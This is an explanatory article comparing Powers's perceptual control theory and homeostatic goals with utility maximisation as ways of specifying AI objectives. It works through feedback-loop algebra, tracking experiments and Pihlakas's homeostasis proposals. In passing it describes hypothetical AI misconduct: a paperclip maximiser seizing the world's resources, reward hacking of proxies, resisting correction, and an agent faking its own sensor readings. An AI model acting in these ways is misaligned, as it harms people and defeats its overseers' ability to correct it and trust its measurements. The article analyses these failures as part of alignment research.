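# Perceptual control theory and homeostatic goals as alternatives to utility maximisation in AI

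## Goals to maximise and goals to hold steady

Perceptual control theory is an account of behaviour that the American engineer William T. Powers developed from 1960 onwards. Its central claim is that living things act to keep what they perceive close to certain preferred levels, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees. Powers called such a level a reference value; other fields call it a setpoint. Biologists use an older word, homeostasis, for the way an organism keeps its temperature, water, blood sugar and so on within the range in which it can live. AI theory usually describes a goal as a quantity for the agent to make as large as possible. Since about 2017 a few AI safety researchers have argued that artificial agents should instead have goals of the kind Powers and the biologists describe.

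### Utility and the maximiser

The usual way to describe an agent's goals comes from economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

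Suppose a machine makes paperclips and its utility is the number of clips it ends up with. It can take a safe job that yields 100 clips, or a risky one that yields 300 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The safe job has an expected utility of 100 and the risky job has 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 0 = 150, so a maximiser takes the risky job. If the machine can then repeatedly bet all its clips, with an even chance of tripling them or losing them all, it will keep betting, although the chance that it has any clips left after ten bets is below one in a thousand.

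In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the idea of maximisation back to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should act to maximise expected value. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner quantity called utility in 1738, and von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied axioms in 1944. Russell calls the use of this idea in AI the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. One example is reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives numerical rewards and learns by trial and error to maximise the total it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less.

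Russell also puts control engineering inside the standard model, because control engineers minimise cost functions. This suggests that the contrast between maximising a quantity and holding it steady is less sharp than it may seem. For example, one can describe a thermostat as an optimiser with a modest objective, which is to minimise the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees.

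### Three shapes of goal

The paperclips come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, retold in a Quanta Magazine column. Someone gives a superintelligent AI, one that far outperforms people at almost everything, the goal of maximising paperclip production. The AI increases its own power to pursue that goal and eventually takes all the world's resources to make more clips, and humanity dies out. Nobody gave the machine a hostile purpose. A natural explanation is that its designers made the mistake of leaving out any notion of "enough".

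A goal can specify "enough" in several ways, and people often confuse them. The table gives three rules for turning a number of clips, *n*, into utility.

| Goal | Rule | 0 clips | 100 clips | 300 clips | 1,000,000 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | *n* | 0 | 100 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| Bounded | *n* / (*n* + 100) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9999 |
| Satiable (exactly 100) | minus the distance from 100 | −100 | 0 | −200 | −999,900 |

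Under the bounded rule, the risky job has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375, against 0.5 for the safe job. Under the satiable rule, the risky job has an expected utility of −150, against 0 for the safe job. Both agents therefore choose the safe job, which may be why people confuse the two kinds of goal. The agents choose differently when somebody offers them a million free clips. The agent whose goal is exactly 100 clips declines, while the agent with bounded utility accepts and would accept a second million for a further gain of about 0.00005. Its utility rises more and more slowly but never stops rising, so it always prefers more clips.

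A curve can also flatten without being bounded. The logarithm, for example, rises more and more slowly but eventually passes any limit. Some satiable goals are met equally well by a surplus, so 5,000 clips satisfy "at least 100 clips" as well as 100 do. A homeostatic objective is stricter because both too much and too little are worse than the target amount.

The distinction between goals to maximise and goals to hold steady doesn't specify how an agent chooses its actions. "Exactly 100 paperclips" is still a utility function, and a maximiser can maximise it. So an "alternative to utility maximisation" may mean giving a maximiser a goal to hold something steady, or building something that does not maximise at all. Much of the disagreement over homeostatic goals arises because some writers mean the first and others mean the second.

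### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely measure what they care about, so they give the machine a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Russell's example is the software that selects posts on social media. Its purpose, at least as users would like it, is to show people what they want to see, and its proxy is how often they click. The software can get more clicks by learning each person's tastes, or by changing the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Russell holds that the algorithms learn to do the latter. He supports this with a 2019 magazine article he co-wrote, so the example is better as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measurement of it.

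Goodhart's law states the problem in general terms. In the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People trust a measure because it usually rises and falls with the thing of interest, as when people mostly click on what they like. Someone trying to raise the measure will look for anything that raises it, including unusual situations in which the thing of interest does not rise too. A stronger search finds more of these situations. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could offer the field, treats reward hacking and Goodhart's law as the same thing. It is probably clearer to use "Goodhart's law" for the general tendency and "reward hacking" for what a particular agent does.

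Strathern's sentence about targets also applies to reference values, since they are targets too. If the problem is a faulty measure, aiming for a moderate reading instead of a high one does not fix it. Russell likewise locates the error in our inability to write objectives down completely and correctly, and expects a sufficiently capable machine with any fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. Russell proposes a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour, whereas the homeostatic proposal changes the shape of the objective.

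### Pihlakas's proposal

The fullest statement of that proposal is *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, a January 2025 post by Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.) The post reworks blog posts that go back to 2017. The argument starts from biology. Organisms keep temperature, food, rest and social contact within good-enough ranges rather than purely maximising them, and they suffer when any of these goes far outside its range in either direction.

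When a goal is homeostatic, excess harms the objective the agent is pursuing. An animal that drinks without limit damages its own water balance, quite apart from the meals it misses. Pihlakas's point is therefore stronger than the familiar complaint about a maximiser's side effects, as when a machine ruins everything else to make paperclips. A homeostatic goal gives an agent a reason to avoid excess, whereas an agent under mild optimisation (a general name for designs that pursue a goal without pushing it to the extreme) merely lacks a reason to go further.

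There are also many needs, and they do not substitute for one another. Eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink. If a designer adds all the objectives into one weighted sum, with each counting in proportion to its amount, the agent has an incentive to push whichever is easiest to increase and neglect the rest. If the penalty for each objective instead grows faster than the distance from its target, the worst-served need becomes the most urgent and the agent shifts its effort there.

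Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals have several safety benefits. An agent told to make 100 paperclips makes roughly 100 and, if its other needs are met, is "content to remain idle". It has only a limited amount to gain from any one goal, so it has less reason to take extreme measures. It should also resist correction less, because its design already allows for people to change the setpoints and because an idle agent has little to lose from a new task.

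Pihlakas does not want every goal to have this shape. Money and safeguards against future risks are useful to accumulate, so *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* (Pihlakas, 2025) proposes curves with diminishing returns for them, usually logarithmic ones. These curves flatten but are still unbounded in the sense used above. With the usual squared penalty, the homeostatic goals that both posts call "bounded" are bounded only from above, because utility peaks at the setpoint and has no floor. A need that is far out of range can therefore outweigh everything else. Pihlakas sees this mostly as a merit, since bodily or safety needs would then take priority over the pursuit of money.

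Biology shows that agents with many setpoints can exist and survive for a very long time. It is weaker evidence that the setpoints keep them moderate, because animals are also weak, slow, mortal, surrounded by rivals and unable to copy themselves at will. A well-fed animal may rest because it has enough or because it can't get more. One reader who replied to Pihlakas's January post endorsed the design for agents of about human intelligence that work at about human speed and without large numbers of copies of themselves, which is close to the range that the biological evidence covers. In reply to another reader, Pihlakas called homeostasis necessary but not sufficient.

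### Two literatures with one idea

Powers's theory and the AI work on homeostasis both begin with feedback, in which a system compares a measured level with a preferred one and acts on the difference. Both also assume many such levels at once. Powers arranged them in a hierarchy in which higher systems act by "adjusting reference signals for lower-order systems" (*Behavior: The Control of Perception*, 1973). *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of theories of how minds build knowledge, quotes this line when presenting the theory as a framework for AI. Pihlakas also allows for a hierarchy of objectives with setpoints that change.

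Yet perceptual control theory and the proposals for homeostatic goals in AI developed largely separately. In the January post, Pihlakas names control theory and cybernetics, the mid-century study of feedback in animals and machines, as obvious parallels and wonders why nobody speaks of "cybernetic alignment", but does not mention Powers. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024), which presents a set of test environments for homeostatic agents, takes its biology from an anatomy textbook and its economics from an economics textbook, and does not cite Powers either. Other AI work on homeostasis draws on a different source. *Exploring the effects of robotic design on learning and neural control* (2023), a robotics dissertation, credits the idea chiefly to the English psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. People who worry about AI have discussed Powers's 1973 book at length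 on their forums, but those discussions have had little visible influence on the proposals for homeostatic goals.

Perceptual control theorists seem to pay just as little attention to AI safety. The International Association for Perceptual Control Theory (IAPCT, 2025) listed 24 talks, workshops and panels for its conference that October, most of them on psychotherapy, mental health and social questions. One panel dealt with AI and machine learning, and its abstract mentions autonomous systems and simulating human behaviour but not safety. In the talk closest to alignment, which was about people, Tom Cochrane proposed treating morality as a control system with two opposed values, relieving suffering and not interfering, which work like the heating and cooling of a thermostat. A conference programme is limited evidence of what individual authors read and cite, but IAPCT's website gives a similar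 impression. It groups AI with robotics and lists work on object recognition, speech and animated sign language. Powers's broader perspective is often overlooked even in robotics, where feedback is everywhere, according to *PCT and Beyond* (2016), which applies his ideas to machines that communicate.

The separation between the two traditions is a problem because they differ on a point that matters for safety. In Powers's theory, a system controls its perceptual signal, which is its own internal measurement, and it controls the world only as far as that measurement is accurate. The AI benchmarks rule out inaccurate measurements by design. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), a set of text-based tests for language models, gives the model the true level of each variable, and the model can change that level only by acting in the simulation. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model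 can aim at a target, but it cannot show what an agent would do if it could change its own measurements directly.

The case for homeostatic goals therefore depends on three questions, and answering yes to one does not settle the others. Does an attainable target limit effort, so that an agent slows down as it approaches 100 paperclips and stops when it has them? Does it limit planning, given that an agent with 100 paperclips could still look for ways to become more certain of the count or to protect it? Does it stop an agent from gaming its measurements, when a false reading of 100 would satisfy the goal as fully as a true one?

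## How Powers's control loops hold perceptions near reference values

Before he became known for a theory of behaviour, Powers designed electronic and optical systems for scientists, and the theory reflects his engineering background. Its basic unit is a feedback loop. Most of its predictions about effort, accuracy and conflict follow from a few lines of algebra.

### One loop, step by step

Take a thermostat that controls a heater. The thermometer's reading is the perceptual signal, *p*. The dial holds the reference value, *r*, which is 20 degrees here. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the reference value to get the error:

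*e* = *r* − *p*

The heater's output, *o*, is the error multiplied by the gain, *G*. We can measure it as the number of degrees that the heating adds to the room:

*o* = *G* × *e*

The disturbance, *d*, is the temperature the room would have with no heating at all. The room's temperature, which the thermometer reads correctly for now, is the sum of the two:

*p* = *o* + *d*

Each quantity depends on another, so there is no first cause in the loop and the equations have to be solved together. Putting the first two into the third gives *p* = *G*(*r* − *p*) + *d*. Collecting the terms in *p*, and then using *o* = *p* − *d*, gives:

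*p* = (*G* × *r* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

*o* = *G* × (*r* − *d*) / (1 + *G*)

With a reference value of 20 and a gain of 50, the loop settles as follows.

| Temperature without heating (*d*) | Perceptual signal (*p*) | Error (*e*) | Output (*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.80 | 0.20 | 9.80 |
| 0 | 19.61 | 0.39 | 19.61 |
| −31 | 19.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| −100 | 17.65 | 2.35 | 117.65 |

When the temperature the room would have without heating falls from 10 to 0 degrees, the heater's output doubles and the room cools by only a fifth of a degree. A small error always remains because the heater in this simple loop produces heat only when there is an error.

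The last row uses a temperature colder than anywhere on Earth, but it shows that a fixed target limits how warm the room gets without limiting the heater's effort. The reference value is still 20, yet the heater works twelve times as hard as in the first row. The disturbance determines the effort, so a loop that is very close to its reference value may be working as hard as it can to stay there.

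The limit on effort has to come from elsewhere, usually the actuator, which does the physical work. If the heater can add at most 50 degrees, it reaches that limit when *d* is −31. Below −31, the room cools by one degree for every degree the disturbance falls, so at −100 the room is at −50. A lower gain reduces effort too, but it also weakens control. With a gain of 1 and a disturbance of −100, the output is 60 and the room is at −40. With the same disturbance, raising the gain from 50 to 500 increases the output only from about 118 to 120 and brings the room to 19.76.

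*Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) gives the general version of these equations, with separate constants for the sensor, the output and the environment. The product of these constants is the loop gain, which measures how strongly a signal affects itself after one trip round the loop. If the system's actions don't affect what it senses, the loop gain is zero and the disturbance alone determines the perceptual signal.

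All this assumes an accurate thermometer. If it reads five degrees too high, the thermostat will hold the reading at 19.9 and the room at 14.9, and the loop will not detect the error. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, concluded that anyone who builds such a system for their own use must make its input depend strictly on the thing they want controlled and protect it from every other influence.

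The equations above describe where the loop settles, but not how it gets there. Suppose a computer works through the loop in steps, starting with the heater off and *d* at 10. The error is 10, so the output jumps to 500 and the room to 510 degrees. The next error is −490, the next output is −24,500, and the swings keep growing. Powers showed that this can be prevented by moving the output only a fraction of the way towards its computed value at each step. With a gain of 50, a fraction of 1/51 takes the output straight to 9.80, where it stays, but with a fraction of 2/51 or more the output never settles.

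Psychologists had long objected that feedback is too slow and unstable to explain skilled movement. In IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered*, Powers replies that a properly damped loop can settle within one reaction time. He blames the objection largely on Ashby, who in Powers's view knew nothing about stabilising control systems.

### Finding out what an organism controls

The formula for output implies that when the gain is high, the output is very close to *r* − *d*, whatever the exact gain. Gains of 50 and 500 give outputs of 9.80 and 9.98 when *d* is 10. This limits what anyone can learn by studying behaviour from outside. An observer who records the weather and the heating will find a very regular relationship between them but learn almost nothing about the thermostat.

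Powers called this the behavioural illusion. The example in the 1978 paper is a bird whose eyes are fixed in its head. When a bug crosses its view, the bird turns its head by exactly the angle the bug has moved. On Powers's account, the bird is keeping the bug's image still on its retina, and the two angles match so precisely because of geometric optics. The turn looks like a finely calibrated response to a stimulus, but if the tracking is good, the image hardly moves, so there is hardly any stimulus to respond to.

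Another example is the standard experiment in which a rat presses a lever for food. Suppose the rat controls its rate of eating with a reference value of 6 pellets a minute, and the apparatus delivers one pellet for every 10 presses. If the rat controls well, it will press 60 times a minute. If each pellet then requires 20 presses, it should press 120 times a minute, so it works harder when each press yields less food. If the experimenter restores the 10-press requirement and drops 2 free pellets a minute into the dish, pressing should fall to 40. With 6 free pellets a minute the rat should stop, because its goal is satiable and has already been met. The pellet numbers are only illustrative, but Powers derived both the rise and the fall in pressing from the loop equations and reported that they agree with what experimenters had observed. He noted that requiring very many presses per pellet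 would introduce other effects.

Watching an organism's behaviour doesn't directly show what it controls, so Powers proposed a test. The experimenter guesses that the organism is controlling some quantity and gently disturbs that quantity. If it moves much less than it would without control, because the organism's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess is probably right. The experimenter then stops the organism from sensing the quantity. Control should fail, because the organism has to sense the quantity to control it.

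In the 1978 experiments, practised subjects held a stick that moved a bar of light up and down on a screen. A computer added a disturbance, a slowly varying random number, to the bar's position, so subjects saw only the combined effect of the disturbance and their own movement. They were asked to hold the bar level with a row of dots for a minute, and they kept it there to within about 2% of full scale. The stick's movements were a near mirror image of the disturbance. Powers estimated the loop gain as at least 30 for most subjects.

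Powers then put four bars on the screen. The stick moved all of them, each bar had its own random disturbance, and the subject privately picked one to hold still. The test easily identified the chosen bar. Covering it with cardboard destroyed control, while covering the others made no difference. The stick's movements correlated above 0.99 with the chosen bar's disturbance, which the subject could not see, but usually below 0.1 with the bar's position, the only thing that could have guided the hand. A psychologist using the usual method of looking for correlated causes would therefore have wrongly ruled out the bar's position.

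Powers and colleagues describe a demonstration that readers can try. A person uses a mouse to move a dot round the sides of a rectangle on the screen. The program then displays the path of the mouse, which is almost a perfect circle, because the program converts the circular movement of the mouse into the rectangular movement of the dot. People do not notice this while they are tracing, and they still feel that their hand moved in a rectangle even after they learn that it did not.

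### How closely the model fits

The loop also makes numerical predictions about individual people. In the usual task, a target wanders up and down a screen and a person tries to keep a cursor on it. The perceptual signal is the distance between cursor and target. The model compares this with a reference value, usually near zero, and moves the cursor at a speed that grows with the error. It has four adjustable numbers: the gain, the reference value, a delay between seeing and moving, and a damping constant that makes the output gradually decay. A computer adjusts them until the model's cursor follows the person's as closely as possible.

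In one run that Powers and colleagues report, the model's cursor differed from the person's by an average of 3.6% of the target's range. The best-fitting delay was about 133 milliseconds, and without any delay the difference grew to 6%. For comparison, the person was off target by 10% of the range, so a model that simply kept its cursor on the target would have differed from the person's cursor by 10%. The feedback model came much closer than that, so it must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes.

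Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) ran a larger test in *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*. Twenty adults each did three blocks of 15 one-minute tracking runs, the last block a week after the others. The researchers fitted a model to each person's first block and used it to predict the other two. The predictions were off by 2.05% of the target's range in the second block and by 1.82% a week later, when the target moved in patterns that had not been used to fit any of the models.

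The result is good but less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had set the difficulty so that each person's own tracking error was below 3% in trial runs. Simply predicting that the cursor would be on the target would already have been fairly accurate. Models fitted to other people did nearly as well, missing by 2.11% and 1.91%. The difference was statistically reliable but tiny, so the models mostly capture how a competent person does this task.

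The theory has more difficulty explaining how people track predictable targets. People lag behind a target that moves at random, as a simple feedback loop with a delay should, but they show no such lag when the target repeats a regular pattern. Many researchers have therefore concluded that the brain predicts the target's movement. *Sensorimotor delays in tracking may be compensated by negative feedback control* (Parker, Weightman and colleagues, 2020) offers a simpler explanation, in which the target's speed shifts its perceived position forward, so that ordinary feedback can follow it without a lag. This explanation keeps the control loop but gives the perceptual signal part of the role that other theories assign to prediction.

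The only systematic review, *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory in tracking* (2020), found 13 studies, with 53 participants in total, that had fitted the model to tracking data. It concluded that people do control perceptions to their own reference values and act against disturbances. It also noted that the studies covered a narrow range of conditions, and called for comparisons with rival models such as optimal control theory, in which the brain computes the movements that minimise some cost. Such comparisons seem needed, because a close fit shows that a feedback loop is enough to produce the behaviour but doesn't rule out other mechanisms that might fit as well.

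### Higher loops set the references of lower ones

A person sets a thermostat's reference value by turning a dial. Nobody outside an organism can set its reference values, so the higher loops in Powers's hierarchy have to set them for the lower loops.

Consider a driver who wants to stay 40 metres behind the next car and finds that the gap is only 30. The loop that controls the gap acts on the pedals only through a second loop, which controls speed. The gap loop's output lowers the speed loop's reference value from perhaps 100 to 95 kilometres an hour, and the speed loop eases off the accelerator until the perceived speed is 95. If the road then climbs, the speed loop presses the accelerator harder to hold that speed, without any change in the gap loop's output.

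This arrangement solves the old puzzle of why the reflexes that hold the limbs in position against disturbances don't resist when a person decides to move an arm. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher loop shifts the reference value of the loops that hold the arm, so it doesn't have to overpower the reflexes. The same reflexes then carry the arm to its new position and resist bumps along the way.

Powers's 1973 book proposed nine levels, which *The Construction of Reality in an AI* lists as intensity, sensation, configuration, transition, sequence, relationships, program control, principles and system concepts. The taste of steak is a sensation, a posture is a configuration and walking is a sequence. Honesty is a principle, and a person's idea of physics or of a baseball team is a system concept. Later versions of the theory have eleven levels. In a 1973 article in *Science*, Powers held that the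 reference values at the top are inherited.

The evidence is best for the lower levels of Powers's hierarchy. In *The Nature of Robots*, a series for the home-computer magazine *BYTE*, Powers (1979) built a working simulation of two levels of loops controlling three muscles. In 1986 the psychologist Richard Marken asked six volunteers to use a paddle in each hand to keep three lines evenly spaced and a fixed distance apart. The behaviour of a hierarchical model correlated with theirs at close to 0.99.

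Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, tested three levels of the hierarchy together. Sixteen students watched a shape that jumped round the screen, and tried to keep it a circle, keep it moving clockwise, or keep its sizes in the order small, medium, large. Since the same button press corrected every change, Marken and colleagues reasoned that the three tasks should be equally hard if complex behaviour is slow because complex movements must be organised. If it is slow because complex perceptions must be built, the higher-level tasks should need a slower display. Students could control the shape even at 50 milliseconds a frame, but their control of the sequence improved significantly only when the display slowed to 450. This fits the hierarchy, but the display probably explains part of the effect, because a single frame shows that a circle has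 become a square, whereas a change of direction or order appears only across several frames.

There is very little support for the higher levels of Powers's hierarchy. Robert Lindsay reviewed Powers's book for *Science* in "Behaving Man" (1974) and found a sharp drop in credibility at about the sixth level. He pointed out that the description of the eighth and ninth levels no longer mentions neural signals or comparators, the parts that subtract perception from reference. In 2011 Powers and colleagues still called the top three levels tentative. This matters for using the theory in AI because the goals people most want an AI to have, such as honesty, sit on the eighth level. Nobody has shown how to build an input function that turns the world into a reliable signal for honesty.

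### Two loops on one variable

Many loops can run at once if each controls a different quantity, but two loops conflict when they control the same quantity with different reference values. Suppose two thermostats, both able to heat and cool, share a room that would be at 22 without them. Both have a gain of 50, but one has a reference value of 20 and the other 24.

Alone, the first thermostat would cool the room with an output of about −2, and the second would heat it with an output of about 2. Together they give:

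*p* = 50 × (20 − *p*) + 50 × (24 − *p*) + 22

The solution is *p* = 22. The first thermostat has an error of −2 and an output of −100, and the second has an error of 2 and an output of 100. The room is at the same temperature as it would be with both switched off, yet each thermostat is producing fifty times the output it would alone. With gains of 500, the outputs are −1,000 and 1,000. Powers concluded in the 1973 book that the better the control systems, "the more violent and disabling is the result of conflict" (quoted in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems*, 2013).

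As long as the outputs have no limit, the pair still controls the room's temperature. It behaves like one thermostat with a gain of 100 and a reference value of 22, a temperature that nobody chose. Powers's test would detect a controlled quantity here but would miss the conflict unless the experimenter also measured each thermostat's output.

Real outputs have limits. Suppose neither machine can exceed 50 in either direction. The first is then cooling as hard as it can whenever the room is above 21, and the second is heating as hard as it can whenever it is below 23. Between 21 and 23 their outputs cancel and cannot change, so if the weather warms the room by half a degree within that range, nothing counters the rise, even though both thermostats are working. With gains of 500, this uncontrolled range grows from 2 degrees wide to 3.8.

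Powers thought inner conflict in people was like this, and he considered it the most serious malfunction of the brain short of physical damage. Conflict disables parts of the hierarchy as effectively as cutting them out would, but their outputs still act on everything else. He compared it to two people on opposite sides of a swinging door, each pushing harder as the other pushes back.

An agent with many homeostatic goals can behave extremely even when each goal is moderate. Each thermostat here has a target only 2 degrees away, and the extreme effort arises because the two targets are incompatible. A designer who checked each goal separately would find nothing wrong. In Powers's hierarchy, a higher loop can resolve the conflict by changing one of the two reference values, but something has to detect the conflict first.

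### Reorganisation

According to *PCT and Beyond*, Powers distinguished three kinds of learning: storing information in memory, solving problems, and reorganisation, which changes the control systems themselves. Reorganisation is the most distinctive and least tested of the three.

Powers assumed that organisms must keep some variables, such as those behind hunger and pain, near inherited reference values to survive. He called a persistent error in these variables intrinsic error. While it lasts, a separate system randomly changes the hierarchy's gains, connections and so on. These changes slow down as the error falls and stop when it reaches zero.

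Later versions of reorganisation copy the way the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. *E. coli* can't steer towards food, so it swims in a straight line while conditions improve and tumbles into a new random direction when they get worse. Reorganisation likewise keeps changing the hierarchy in one direction while intrinsic error is falling and picks a new direction at random when the error rises.

An animal's temperature could be one of these variables, with a reference value of 20 and a disturbance of 10. If the temperature loop starts out wired backwards, with a gain of −0.5, it cools the animal when the animal is cold, and the temperature settles at 0. The first random change makes the gain −0.6 and the temperature drops to −5, so the system tries another direction. This time the gain rises, and the temperature reaches 15 at a gain of 1 and 18.3 at a gain of 5. By then the error is small,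 the changes have almost stopped, and the system has corrected the wiring without the animal needing to know it was backwards.

A brain has far more to adjust than the single number in the toy example. Lindsay thought reorganisation was the weakest part of the book, because there are so many ways to arrange a hundred billion neurons into nine levels of feedback control and so few of them would work. The bacterial method came after that review and is much better than blind shuffling, since it uses the direction of improvement. But the 2020 review of tracking studies found that none of them had modelled reorganisation, so the best evidence for the theory doesn't test its account of learning.

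While a single loop varies one output to reduce one error, reorganisation searches through possible designs for the whole system. Powers's account places no limit on what the search may try while the error lasts. The search can end because its target is attainable, but an animal in a place where the target is out of reach would keep reorganising itself indefinitely.

### Robots built on the theory

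Lindsay wrote in 1974 that he would like to see a walking robot built to Powers's blueprint. The closest Powers himself came was a simulation, published in 2008, of an arm with fourteen joint angles and a control loop for each. All fourteen loops reorganised at the same time and independently. At first, disturbances pushed the joints far from their reference values, but over time the joints followed their references more closely. Reorganisation succeeded here, but each loop controlled a single clear variable, and the designer had already decided which fourteen variables mattered.

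Engineers have since used the architecture in physical robots, including rovers, arms and a robot that balances on two wheels. Balancing is a good test because the robot, like any upright pendulum, falls over unless something corrects it constantly. Engineers usually start designing a controller for this task with a mathematical model of the machine. The controller based on Powers's theory instead stacks five simple loops, each of which sets the reference value for the next. It keeps the robot upright by correcting errors as they arise, without predicting how the robot will move.

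These machines show that stacked loops can do useful work outside a simulation with little computation, but not that such loops are enough for more demanding tasks. Boston Dynamics, whose walking robots are among the best known, has said it has relied on model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly simulates the next few moments and picks the best course of action. The 2020 review still listed robots with hierarchical perceptual control as future work that would test whether the theory's account of action is plausible.

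### How psychology received the theory

Most psychologists have never adopted Powers's theory, and few have tried to refute it. Marken writes in the foreword to *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989), a collection of papers, that people had misunderstood and ignored Powers but had rarely disagreed with him. Powers admits in the preface that he and his collaborators had expected quick support in 1960, and says they spent the following decades writing the same article over and over for different audiences. Powers (1993) still called the theory a minority position in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*.

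Powers gave several explanations for why psychologists overlooked the reference value. In his 1978 paper, he blamed a diagram in Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948), the book that named the field. The arrow marked "input" represents the reference value, which a user sets from outside. Psychologists took it for a sensory stimulus, so they saw a stimulus-response device with some feedback added. Experiments on pilots and gunners reinforced the misunderstanding. The experimenter told the subject where to hold the needle and recorded any departure from that position as error, so nobody noticed that the subject could have chosen a different position. A pilot, for example, can keep the artificial horizon off centre to lose height.

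In 1989 the explanation was more sociological. Psychologists relied on reinforcement, the idea that rewards strengthen the behaviour that precedes them, and Powers was telling them there was no such thing. He came to think it had been naive to expect a science to give up its main explanatory tool in a decade or two. By 1993 he was also complaining that engineers objected to the unfamiliar way he drew control systems.

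There is probably some truth in this explanation, but it is convenient because it lets supporters dismiss every sceptic as someone who has failed to understand. Lindsay is a counterexample. His review explains the theory accurately and agrees with Powers that stimulus and response can't account for the many ways an animal reaches the same end. He had specific doubts about the higher levels and about learning. More than forty years later, in a 2015 letter giving permission to republish the review, Lindsay wrote that he had felt at the time that the work was misunderstood and undervalued. His two doubts have nevertheless held up well. The theory's supporters have applied it to psychotherapy, sociology and child development, but most of the careful measurements still come from people following a dot on a screen.

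The algebra of the loop does not depend on any of this, so an AI designer can use it without accepting that people have nine levels of perception. Powers and colleagues trace it to H. S. Black, a telephone engineer who realised in August 1927 that feedback could make an amplifier almost unaffected by changes in its own vacuum tubes. Control engineers have used the same principle ever since.

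## How a controller differs from a maximiser and a satisficer

A thermostat set to 20 degrees and a planner whose goal is a room at 20 degrees have the same target, and on an ordinary day they may produce the same temperature. But they reach it by different methods, so their behaviour differs when conditions change or a new way of reaching the target becomes available.

### Three rules for one room

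In 2015, people discussing Powers's theory on an AI forum summarised the difference in three one-line rules. Let *x* be the room's temperature and *u* the effort a machine applies to it.

- A maximiser chooses the *u* that makes *x* as large as possible.
- A lazy satisficer chooses the smallest *u* that gets *x* to a threshold.
- A controller sets *u* to *G* × (*r* − *x*), the gain times the error.

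Suppose the machine can heat or cool the room by up to 50 degrees. The satisficer's threshold and the controller's reference value are both 20, and the gain is 50, as in the earlier examples. The satisficer also needs a correct forecast of the temperature each setting would produce.

| Temperature without the machine | Maximiser | Lazy satisficer | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | heats by 50, room at 60 | heats by 10, room at 20 | heats by 9.80, room at 19.80 |
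| 25 | heats by 50, room at 75 | does nothing, room at 25 | cools by 4.90, room at 20.10 |
| −40 | heats by 50, room at 10 | no setting reaches 20 | heats by 50, room at 10 |

When the room is at 10 degrees, the satisficer and the controller are hard to tell apart. This is probably why people often say "satisficer" when they mean something closer to a controller. At 25 degrees, only the controller cools the room. That difference comes more from the goal than from the mechanism, since a satisficer that aimed for 19 to 21 degrees would cool the room too.

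At −40, the satisficer's rule doesn't select any action, because no available action reaches the threshold. A speaker at a workshop on AI and ethics that year described a simulated robot that provably saved a person from falling into a hole whenever it could find a plan that would work. An earlier audience had asked why the robot didn't try even when it expected to fail. A maximiser or a satisficer has little reason to try, because an attempt that is certain to fail gains nothing. A controller would try anyway, because its effort depends on the size of the error, not the chance of success.

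The table does not cover unexpected changes. Suppose someone opens a window after the machines have chosen their settings, and the temperature the room would have without heating drops from 10 degrees to 0. The satisficer keeps its old setting, which now heats the room to only 10 degrees, until it makes a new forecast. The controller turns up the heating as the room cools and keeps it close to 20 degrees, even though it has no information about the window.

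A plain satisficer accepts any setting that reaches the threshold, including full power. A lazy satisficer looks for the setting that reaches it with the least effort. That makes it an optimiser too, and it can search for the least effort as thoroughly as a maximiser searches for the most heat.

### Umbrellas or the sun

The same discussion included a story about an AI in charge of street lighting. One person had suggested that it might destroy the sun to stop the streets from being too bright. Another replied that it might buy some umbrellas, a much more proportionate response. A linear controller's response is literally proportional to the error, so twice the excess light produces twice the corrective effort.

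However, responding in proportion to the error does not by itself lead a controller to a mild remedy such as umbrellas. Suppose the target is 10 lux (a unit of illumination) and the midday sun delivers 100,000. The error is enormous, so the controller's equation gives an enormous output. A real street-light controller can only switch off its lamps, so the street stays far too bright until evening. The controller leaves the sun alone mainly because a lamp switch can't affect it.

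The story came with a warning about combining a controller with an optimiser, a program that searches for the best way to remove the error. A designer might let the controller work out how much correction the street needs and let the optimiser choose the method. The search does not favour methods whose side effects are in proportion to the error. If destroying the sun removes more of the excess light than umbrellas do, and nothing else counts against it, the optimiser will choose it.

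Giving the machine modest tools may not help much. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate designs, often find solutions that surprise the algorithms' programmers. Even an output as simple as a line of text can have complicated effects if people act on it.

### Comparing plans and steering

*Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, separates two things that people call optimisation. Selection means generating candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. Only the final choice matters, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent scoring it. Control means acting as events unfold, along a single path where no step can be undone and each step changes the later options. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile.

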